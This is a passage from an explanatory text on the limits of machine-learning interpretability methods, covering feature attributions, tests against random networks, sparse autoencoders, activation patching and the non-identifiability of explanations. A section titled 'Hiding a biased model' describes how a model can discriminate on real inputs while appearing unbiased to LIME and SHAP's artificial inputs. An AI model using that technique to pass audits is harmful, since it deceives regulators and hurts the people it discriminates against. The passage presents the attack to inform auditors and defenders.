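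Averages can also hide interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Molnar and colleagues simulated an outcome that falls by 6 for each unit of *x*₂ when *x*₃ is negative, and rises by 6 when *x*₃ is positive. In a partial dependence plot, which shows a model's average prediction as one feature changes, the line for *x*₂ was almost flat because the rises and falls cancelled out. Drawing a separate line for each data point reveals the two groups, and plotting *x*₂ and *x*₃ together shows that *x*₃ separates them. LIME and ordinary Shapley values have a related weakness, because they fold interactions into the scores of single features. Some newer versions report a separate score for each pair of features.

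Most methods also give a single number without a margin of error. That number can vary because the software randomly samples altered inputs, and because different training data would have produced a different model. In a simulation with only 100 training cases, a feature that had no effect appeared to have one. Repeating the calculation with the same model measures the variation from sampling altered inputs. To draw conclusions about the world rather than one model, the analyst also has to retrain the model several times on new samples of training data.

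Testing many features makes false alarms more likely. If an analyst tests 50 useless features and accepts a 5 per cent risk of error on each, the chance that at least one looks important is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A standard correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.1 per cent for each feature. This brings the overall risk back to about 5 per cent, but the analyst will miss more features that do matter.

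The last mistake is to read an association as a cause. Molnar and colleagues simulated five features, only two of which caused the outcome. A linear model predicted the outcome very well, but gave all five features weights with a magnitude of roughly a third. A prediction model uses any feature that improves its predictions, including effects of the outcome. An analyst can sometimes interpret such results causally, but only with knowledge of which features affect which, and no attribution method supplies that.

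### What an attribution can't tell an applicant

An analyst who follows all this advice may still be unable to tell from an attribution what would happen if a feature changed, which is what many people want to know. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average or baseline output. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if it treats a feature that doesn't interact with any others as it would treat that feature alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Integrated gradients adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from a baseline input, such as a black image, to the real one.

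They imagine a user who has to decide between two descriptions of a model, for example that the score rises with income near the applicant's own income, or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the chance of accepting "rises" when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of detecting "falls" when that is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem says that for any rule the user might follow,

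specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Feature attributions that satisfy completeness and linearity can fail to show whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower a model's output. In a model that scores applicants on income alone, completeness requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If she scores 54 and the average is 70, income gets minus 16, whether a small pay rise would raise her score or lower it. Two curves of score against income can both pass through 54 at her income of 31,000, one rising there and the other falling, and both can be shaped elsewhere so that the average is 70. Linearity extends the argument to models with more features.

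The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline data must include some values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. Second, the models under consideration must be flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the applicant, and to vary as the proof requires further away. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size can do this.

Training may seldom produce curves as awkward as this worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked beyond it. They prove that for curves drawn at random from a very simple one-feature family, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the slope at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They moved one feature at a time through 20 values around its original one and recorded whether increasing it raised the output, and whether the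 output varied much at all. They then tried to predict both from the attributions.

SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, LIME and plain gradients (the model's slope at the applicant's own values) sometimes did much better, but not reliably. On the images every method was close to chance, though each test concerned a single pixel, which people would not usually want explained. (Some image heat maps also hardly change when researchers randomise the network's weights, as the next section describes.) The tabular networks were small, and the experiments don't establish an error rate for the models that banks use. They do show that the theorem's relevance isn't limited to functions designed to make these methods fail.

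Another defence is that Shapley values were never meant to predict the effect of a change, only to divide the gap between a prediction and a baseline among the features, which they do correctly. This seems right, but people also use them to judge what a change would do. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of survival. The theorem rules out that inference unless something more is known about the model.

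The result does not apply in every case. If the model is linear, the usual methods recover its behaviour exactly. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. And anyone who can run the model can test a change directly, as the bank's auditors did when they raised the income entry by 4,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes for a model whose output can't change faster than its inputs. If a user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent, about 20,000 runs would detect such an effect over 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. For one feature, their formula gives 92 per cent after five runs. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so this is practical for a few entries on a loan form but not for a whole photograph.

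The theorem concerns complete and linear attribution methods, and what a user can infer from them about changes in a feature. Later writers have sometimes overstated it. Sarpong and Commey, for example, describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, and that methods must therefore disagree.

### When methods disagree

Feature attribution methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, but they expected the methods to agree about which features mattered most, in what order, and whether each one raised or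 lowered the output. One recalled two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on records of criminal defendants, with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. Disagreement was stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but integrated gradients and a smoothed version of plain gradients had almost no correlation (0.001) when they scored single pixels.

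They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, and asked which they would rely on. A third of the reasons concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent it was. Another third concerned plausibility, meaning that the explanation matched the person's intuition. The paper's summary reports that 86 per cent of responses showed either arbitrary rules of thumb or no idea how to resolve a disagreement. That figure is based on the 14 people who said they met disagreements in their own work, of whom seven had a personal rule, five had no answer and two used a measure of faithfulness.

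Attribution methods can disagree without any of them being faulty. The attributions (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) for the two income fields conflict, but both are correct for their purpose. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while integrated gradients divide the change in the model's output from a baseline among the features, so there is no reason to expect them to rank features the same way. Sarpong and Commey conclude that "which is correct?" is usually a badly posed question, and that choosing a method means choosing which mathematical properties to keep. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind each attribution. This would help a careful reader, but it would help the data scientist in the bankruptcy example only if he had already decided what he wanted to know.

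*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a more practical approach and trains models so that different explanation methods agree about them, with a setting that controls how much agreement to aim for. If this makes the model simpler, the methods may agree because the model is easier to explain correctly. But agreement alone isn't evidence of faithfulness, since LIME and independent SHAP would both assign 101 and −100 to the income fields and could still mislead the applicant.

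A single method can also give different rankings when the bank retrains its model. *x*₁ and *x*₂ each predict the outcome perfectly on their own, so one training run might produce a model that uses only the applicant's figure and the next a model that uses only her employer's. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them, so one that stays the same must be wrong about one of the models or leave the two fields tied. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (meaning free of ties, not that the scores add up) when features are strongly related. A computer has checked the proof, which confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. How serious the problem is for a real ranking depends on how closely its features are related.

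A range may be less misleading than a ranking for someone who cares more about the data than about one model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) finds the least and the most that any accurate model relies on a given feature. The range for the employer's income figure would start at zero, because *f* doesn't use it, and extend far above zero. The bank would learn that it can't tell from the data how much the employer's figure matters.

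### Hiding a biased model

Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest model owner can hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP. Both methods test a model on artificial inputs, which often look quite different from real cases. The owner can therefore build a model that discriminates against real people but shows no bias on the artificial inputs. The same weakness appeared with *f* and *g*, whose scores matched for every real applicant and differed only for made-up ones.

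Slack and colleagues tried this on data about criminal defendants, crime in American communities, and German borrowers. The underlying models decided purely by race or, for the borrowers, by gender. They report that standard LIME and SHAP software gave explanations that did not flag race or gender as important. A regulator who relied on these explanations could have approved a discriminatory model.

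The demonstration involves deliberate deception, so we can infer little from it about how often attributions mislead when the model's owner is honest. It matters most when whoever supplies the explanation has an interest in the outcome, such as a lender accused of discrimination. An attribution that shows no sign of discrimination is then weak evidence that the model is fair.

*SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to build explanations that resist this attack. Any such defence needs testing against owners who know about it and have adapted their models. An auditor can also make the attack harder by staying close to real data, for example by rerunning real applications with only the applicant's gender changed. Most of the altered forms will still look like ordinary applications, so a model that decides by gender will probably decide some of them differently from the originals.

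## Do tools that look inside neural networks beat random and simple baselines?

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict which situations were emotional. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this case to warn people who look for explanations inside neural networks.

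The dead salmon seemed to have feelings because the software ran many tests without correcting for their number. A scanner divides the brain into thousands of small cubes, and the software tests each one separately. At the usual 5 per cent level, a test on pure noise comes out positive one time in 20, so 300 independent tests on a dead fish will give about 15 false positives. The chance of getting none is 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. The correction that helped with the 50 useless features also works here, and it lowers the threshold for each of the 300 tests to about one in 6,000.

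An engineer who searches a network's activations runs the same risk, because a single layer can have thousands of units.

### A language model that has learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons* includes a matching demonstration on BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random parameters, so it had learned nothing, and ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each sentence, found the directions in which these averages varied most, and tested whether each direction correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, and they don't expect these weak correlations to survive it.

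They also trained a probe on the random network's activations, and it predicted the sentiment of unseen sentences better than chance. The pattern is real, so correcting for multiple tests wouldn't make it disappear. Even a random BERT turns each word into its own list of numbers, so a sentence with "awful" in it produces different activations from one with "superb", and a probe can learn the difference. It would be a mistake to conclude from the probe's success that BERT had learned something about sentiment.

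### Testing against random copies

To find out whether training made a difference, an analyst can repeat the whole analysis on networks that have had none. She first chooses a score, such as the probe's accuracy, and measures it on the trained network. She then makes *K* copies of the network with random parameters, trains a new probe on each and measures the same score. Finally, she calculates

*p* = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (*K* + 1)

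Suppose *K* is 99 and the probe on the trained network is right 82 per cent of the time. If three of the random copies reach 82 per cent, *p* is 4/100, or 0.04, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. If 30 do, *p* is 0.31, and the 82 per cent is weak evidence that training mattered, even though it is far better than guessing. If none does, *p* is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 copies allow.

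The 1s in the formula represent the trained network. If training made no difference, the trained network's score would be one of 100 similar scores, and it would be in the top five 5 per cent of the time.

If the analyst tests every layer, she faces the same multiple-comparisons problem as the salmon study. With 12 layers, the corrected threshold is 0.05/12, or 1/240. The smallest p-value she can get from 99 copies is 1/100, so she needs at least 239 copies.

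She also has to decide what to randomise, since each choice answers a different question.

| What the analyst randomises | What she can find out |
|---|---|
| All the parameters | Whether training matters, or this design of network would give the same result on this text anyway |
| Everything except the word embeddings (the numbers that stand for single words) | Whether the later layers add anything to the embeddings |
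| One block of layers | Whether the result depends on what that block learned |
| The axes of the activations, by a random rotation | Whether individual units matter, or only the overall geometry |
| The labels, by shuffling them | Whether the activations have any relation to the labels |

The wrong baseline can make a test useless. The random BERT would probably pass the test with shuffled labels, because its activations carry information about the words. Rotating the activations doesn't change what a linear probe can read, so it can't test a probe, but it is a good test of a claim about a single neuron. The analyst can also use copies of the model saved partway through training to find out when a property appeared.

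*The Dead Salmons* reports three such tests of probes, each with 100 random copies. On 1,000 film-review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. When the probes labelled parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers beat the copies.

The third test used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in a small model from Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The researchers kept the trained word embeddings and randomised the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layers the trained model gave clearly better results than the randomised one. The later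 layers therefore contributed something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The film-review result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment, because the probes were given only an average over each sentence, which discards word order, and the later layers did show a rising trend. But reporting the probe's accuracy as evidence of what BERT had learned would have been overclaiming.

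### Heat maps and dictionaries from random networks

Adebayo and colleagues tried the same idea on image models some years earlier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), they found that heat maps can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomised, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes. If a map outlines a bird equally well for a trained network and a random one, the outline can't be evidence of what the trained network learned about birds. The method may just be picking up edges in the photograph, which don't depend on the weights. A person who checks the map by eye sees a bird and accepts it, so the map is plausible without being faithful to the model.

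Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each model. One version had all its parameters replaced with random ones that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained word embeddings, and a third was the model before training. As a control that should fail, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of every word, so that a repeated word got a different input each time.

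Heap and colleagues then tested how well a language model could explain 100 randomly chosen units from each SAE. They gave Llama 3.1 70B passages that activated a unit and had it describe what the unit responded to. They then gave it passages with certain words marked and had it judge, from the description, whether the right words were marked. For the largest Pythia model, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the control was close to chance. The random versions did relatively badly only for the smaller models.

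Part of the explanation may be that language is already sparse, since any sentence uses only a few of the words in the language. Suppose an input is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list of mostly zeros and *D* holds one direction for each entry. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* produces *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. This changes the directions but not *z*, so an SAE may still be able to find *z*. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small experiments, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can preserve this sparsity and perhaps increase it. They did not determine which effect matters more.

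Defenders of SAEs can reply that the units in random networks are mostly simple detectors of tokens (words or parts of words). Heap and colleagues' own results support this. They used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. A unit that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way.

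This reply seems good, because a unit that responds only to "bank" is very easy to describe correctly and so earns a high score without revealing any learned computation. But entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since the control's units had high entropy because they responded to noise. Heap and colleagues also say they claim only that a high average score doesn't prove SAEs find anything extra in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

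### Do sparse autoencoders find the right features?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE converts an activation vector *x* into a longer list *z*, then rebuilds it as *x̂* = *Wz* + *b*. Each column of *W* is a direction, and each entry of *z* is the amount of that direction to add. Standard training minimises the average of

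‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. Some designs limit the number of active units directly. TopK, for example, keeps only the *k* largest entries for each input. The formula doesn't reward the SAE for finding directions that the language model uses, but researchers hope that good, sparse reconstructions will lead the SAE to those directions.

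Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from features they had chosen. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 features. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 units and set it to use 20 at a time, matching numbers that nobody knows for a real model.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK, one of the three, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. In a more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features, and the others recovered between 7 and 9 per cent.

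The SAEs recovered almost only common features. At the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for more than half of all activations, and the most common 43 per cent account for nearly 99 per cent. An SAE that finds only the common features is therefore more useful than the figure of 8 per cent suggests, unless someone is looking for a rare feature, such as one for an uncommon kind of dangerous request. Explained variance did not show that TopK had found about five times as many features as the other SAEs.

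These artificial features switched on independently of each other, unlike the features of a real network. Korznikov and colleagues got a similar ranking on a benchmark with correlated features, but TopK showed no comparable advantage on real language models.

On real activations, they compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the directions in *W* stayed fixed at random values. In the second, the directions could move during training, but only within a limited angle of their random starting points. In the third, the weights were random and fixed in the encoder, the part that determines which units respond to an input. They trained all of them on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, and repeated some of the tests on Llama 3 8B.

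To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each unit, and a second copy used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the unit. Ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and the best handicapped version scored 0.87, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Sparse probing tests whether a single unit can identify a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing tests whether changing SAE units can alter one fact without altering others. For example, a good edit might change the model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

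| BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random starting points | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write in their summary that their baselines, which are handicapped versions of SAEs, match fully trained SAEs. They report that the baselines scored 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But their table shows that these two scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the fully trained SAE on every measure.

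The paper's own significance tests show that the baselines do not quite match ordinary SAEs. Across models, layers and designs, ordinary SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Chance alone would produce about three such results in 60 tests at the 5 per cent level. Training the SAE fully therefore usually helps, but often by so little that a good score on its own is weak evidence of meaningful features.

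The version that did best on editing was also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so they could turn by up to 37 degrees. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, a direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a direction has almost no chance of lining up closely with any particular feature, but it can be useful without doing so. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers that maximum similarity from 0.6 to about 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68, still close to the ordinary SAE's 0.72, so the extra freedom to turn can't account for most of the score.

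The editing scores also need care because they average success at changing the chosen fact with success at leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing should therefore score about 0.5, and the fixed random directions scored only 0.55. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama, every SAE, including the ordinary ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. A tie there suggests that none of the edits worked well, and is weak evidence about whether training helped.

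Most of these comparisons use three training runs per version. Each SAE took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so the test with 99 random copies would take around 50 days for a single design and layer. Probes take much less computing time, so their users have less excuse for skipping the test.

### Prompts and averages

Even if an SAE beats a random version, it isn't worth using if a simpler method does the job better. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods at detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and at steering, which means getting a model to bring the concept into its answers.

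The simplest way to steer is to ask for the concept in the prompt. Another simple method, difference-in-means, uses a set of texts with the concept and a set without it. The engineer averages the model's activations over each set and subtracts the second average from the first to get a direction *w*. To detect the concept in a new text, she measures how far the model's activations on that text point along *w*. To steer, she adds a multiple of *w* to the activations while the model writes. With an SAE, she looks for a unit whose label fits the concept and increases that unit's activation.

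Wu and colleagues tested two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each task. A language model gave every steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which a low mark pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but an answer that discusses the concept fluently and ignores the instruction gets 0, because any mark of 0 makes the overall score 0.

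Prompting was the best way to steer the model, followed by fine-tuning (training the model further on examples). Difference-in-means was among the best methods for detection. SAEs were not competitive at either task, even though the concepts came from lists of SAE labels. Wu and colleagues also introduced a method that learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. It was competitive at both tasks, so SAEs' poor results don't extend to every method that works on activations.

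In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Its labels came from language models, and a mislabelled unit will steer towards the wrong thing however good the SAE is. They relabelled the units using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched each unit to the tag that its activity best predicted. They then dropped rare tags and units that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these labels, SAEs came close to the AxBench score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning, but still fell short of prompting.

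This is good evidence that bad labels caused part of the SAEs' poor results. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the units that best matched a tag, whereas AxBench started from a sample of concepts and tested each method on all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each unit. Their result shows that some SAE units steer well, but it doesn't show that an engineer who needs a particular concept will find a good unit for it. Their labels also require tagged data, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they needed none.

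They add that prompting can seem an unfair baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. That matters when comparing ways of editing activations, but not to an engineer who just wants the model to mention baseball.

In March 2025, a team at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs and announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues cite the announcement and AxBench as evidence that other methods often do better than SAEs on practical tasks. Some researchers have since turned to proxy tasks, where success stands in for a goal that is harder to measure.

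Discovery might be a fairer test of SAEs. Difference-in-means can find a concept only after someone has thought of it and collected examples, whereas an SAE might find one nobody had thought to look for. Wu and colleagues began with a list of concepts, so their benchmark can't measure discovery. To show that SAEs help with discovery, researchers would have to use them to find something unexpected in a model, confirm it by another method, and check that a simpler search would have missed it.

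### When a random baseline does just as well

A failed metric does not show that the tool failed. If a metric gives the same score to two things known to be very different, the fault is in the metric. Korznikov and colleagues describe their own results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Other tests separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. They suggest the difference lies in the data. A rare word often corresponds to a rare idea, so even a random language model has units that look meaningful. In chess, a useful concept such as a fork, where one piece attacks two others at once, needn't be rare or match any one symbol in the input. It may therefore help to look for properties that a network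 has to compute because they can't be read directly from the input.

The reply about metrics doesn't fully answer the problem, because researchers had used these same scores as evidence that SAEs find real features. By the principle Watson borrowed from Mayo, a test that random networks pass easily gives that claim very little support. The claim may still be true, but it needs better evidence.

An engineer who reports that a unit in the bank's loan network represents irregular income would include in her evidence the scores of the best units that the same search finds in copies of the network with random weights. If her unit clearly scores higher, training probably contributed to its score, but a different and incompatible explanation of the same network might also beat the random copies.

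## Can one network have several incompatible explanations?

Imagine a toy network with one input, two hidden units, A and B, and one output. Each unit copies the input, and the output is on if A or B is on. If an engineer switches off either unit alone while the input is on, the other keeps the output on. She might conclude that neither unit matters.

She then runs the network with the input off, so both units and the output are off. Copying in A's value from the earlier run turns the output on, and so does copying in B's value alone. Now she might conclude that each unit controls the output.

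Both experiments are sound. Units A and B are each sufficient for the output, because switching either one on is enough to produce it. Neither is necessary, because the output survives without it. But the experiments don't identify a single circuit, since A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the network's behaviour.

### What ablation and patching establish

Removing a component from a working run tests whether it is necessary in that run. Engineers call this test noising when they replace the component's activation with one from a failing run. Copying the activation from a working run into a failing one tests whether the component is sufficient to restore the output, which engineers call denoising.

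*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the OR network with an AND network, whose output is on only if both units are on. Removing either unit of the AND network switches the output off, and restoring one alone does nothing, which is the reverse of the OR network. An engineer who only removes components one at a time will therefore miss both units of the OR network, and one who only restores them one at a time will miss both units of the AND network. Language models can contain both structures. Two components may do the same job, like A and B, or a later component may depend on an earlier one, so that both have to work.

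The two tests are easy to mix up. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes them correctly in its text but swaps them in a diagram caption.

The result also depends on what replaces the removed activation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) lists three common choices: zero, the average over a dataset, and the activation from another input. Some researchers prefer the last because zeros and averages can put a network into a state that no real input produces. In the toy network, zero means "off", but if a unit in the bank's loan network always has a value between 5 and 7, setting it to zero might distort the score for reasons unrelated to the unit's usual function.

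### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, which need different remedies.

Estimation error comes from chance and limited data. For example, an engineer might repeat a circuit search with a different random seed and get a different circuit. Ordinary statistics can deal with this. Misspecification means she is considering the wrong kind of explanation, so even the best candidate fits badly, like a straight line fitted to a curve. She can detect it by reporting how much error remains.

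Researchers sometimes measure something other than what they make claims about, as when they take a probe's accuracy to show what a network computes. Comparisons with random networks reveal many such cases.

The remaining failure is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. More data of the same kind won't help. *The Dead Salmons* treats this as the most serious of the four, and gives a definition that starts from three choices. The researcher decides which questions an explanation should answer, which explanations to allow, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation *e* is then

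*L*(*e*) = average over questions *q* of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*)

where *D* is the penalty for a wrong answer. The task is identifiable if exactly one of the allowed explanations has the lowest error.

Suppose the engineer allows four circuits in the toy network: A, B, both units, or neither. She tests each circuit only by switching off everything outside it and checking the output. If the input is on with probability *p*, the empty circuit is wrong with probability *p*, and the other three are never wrong. Choosing the smallest circuit that works rules out the pair but leaves A and B tied. Nothing about the network can break this tie, because swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged.

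She can settle the matter with more tests. With the input off, she switches on A alone, and the output comes on. If the circuit were B alone, the output would have stayed off. Switching on B alone rules out A alone in the same way, so only the circuit containing both A and B predicts the output correctly in every test.

This is an example of overdetermination, where the network itself has several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behavior. It mainly affects ablation and circuit searches, and the proposed remedy is more targeted interventions, like the engineer's. Underspecification occurs when the observations are too few or too similar to choose between explanations. It mainly affects probes, feature attributions and SAEs, and the remedy is to allow fewer explanations, for instance by using only simple probes.

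Overdetermination is harder to handle in a large network than in the toy network, where the engineer knew which units to switch on. In a large network, a backup might work only for some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, whose output is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

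They first ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 parts, or circuits, that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR can be computed in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on. Another is to check whether only the first is on, check whether only the second is on, and accept either. To test whether a group of units stores the result of an intermediate step, they replaced the units' activations with those from another input and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms on this network and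 found 159 places where one or the other fitted perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

The totals depend on how explanations were counted and searched for. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they only put the same algorithm in different units, which matters less to most people than a different algorithm. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a harmless extra connection. But the search for readings left out gates spread over several units, so it missed some explanations.

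Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median found by starting with algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one location for an algorithm.

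XOR may allow so many explanations partly because it has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves each explanation few cases to get right. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but it stopped falling significantly after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody has searched a large language model exhaustively, because it has far too many circuits to list. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at that scale should show why.

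### Fitting an algorithm to a random network

Each explanation in those searches assigned steps of an algorithm to particular units. Researchers who study language models often don't require this, because a concept may be spread over many units. They train an alignment map, which converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and look for the algorithm's steps in those coordinates. If the fit is good, they call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network.

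Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, tested this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm first records whether the giver is the first or second person named, then outputs the other person's name. To test the fit, they replaced the coordinates for the first step with those from another sentence, translated the result back into activations and ran the rest of the network. In this example, if the other sentence names the giver first, the network should now output "Kristi". The score is the share of tests in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

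With a flexible enough map, they scored 100 per cent on Pythia models with random parameters, which had learned nothing.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that, under a few assumptions, a perfect map exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. Roughly, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer and select activations that produce it. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, so it doesn't cover the random models, and the evidence about those comes from experiments.

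A simple precaution is to allow only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not bend them. For a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps fitted well only once the model had learned the task. But this precaution assumes that networks store concepts linearly, and there is evidence that they store some in other ways. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the model did, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

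Researchers can also check an explanation by testing it on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. Testing only on the names used in training would not have revealed the problem.

### When a network makes up for a missing part

In the toy network, B is on all along. A backup in a language model can be harder to notice because it may contribute more only after another component is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one layer at a time by replacing its activations with those from other prompts.

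One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much removing the layer changes that score once the later layers have reacted. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it.

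Later layers compensated when McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer, which moves information between words. A later attention layer often contributed more to the preferred word's score, and some other late layers that normally lower this score lowered it less. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. If such a layer directly adds 10 points to the score for "baseball", removing it would lower the score by only about 3.

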